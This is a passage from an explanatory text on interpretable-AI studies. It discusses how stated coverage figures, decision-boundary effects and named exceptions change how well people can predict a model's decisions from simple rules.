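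In the wine and mushroom study, the rules disagreed with the AI in 10% of cases, but people who worked from memory were wrong in 36%. They would have done much better by following the rules consistently, despite the exceptions.

Reporting coverage could lower people's scores if they try to guess the exceptions. Suppose a rule has 80% coverage and the learner can't tell which cases break it. If she always follows the rule, she scores 80%. If she goes against it in a randomly chosen fifth of cases, to match the stated figure, her expected score is 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A hint with a coverage figure should therefore include advice to follow the rule unless she has a specific reason not to.

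A single coverage figure can also be misleading unless researchers measure it on the kind of cases learners will face. Suppose a rule is right for 78 of 80 people far from the decision boundary and 12 of 20 people close to it. Its coverage is 90% overall but only 60% near the boundary, where the income study chose all its cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they asked people to change one feature of a wine so that the AI would reverse its decision. People who had learned the rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for those who had learned the weights. The rules matched the AI on 90% of the wines in the prediction task, but their thresholds were apparently not where the AI's decisions changed.

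Naming the exceptions would be more useful than counting them. A learner can correct her prediction if the hint is "over, except for farmers", but not if it is "over in 90% of cases". Naming exceptions makes the rule longer, but a little extra length may be acceptable, since people in the same study did about as well with trees of up to three questions as with trees of up to two.
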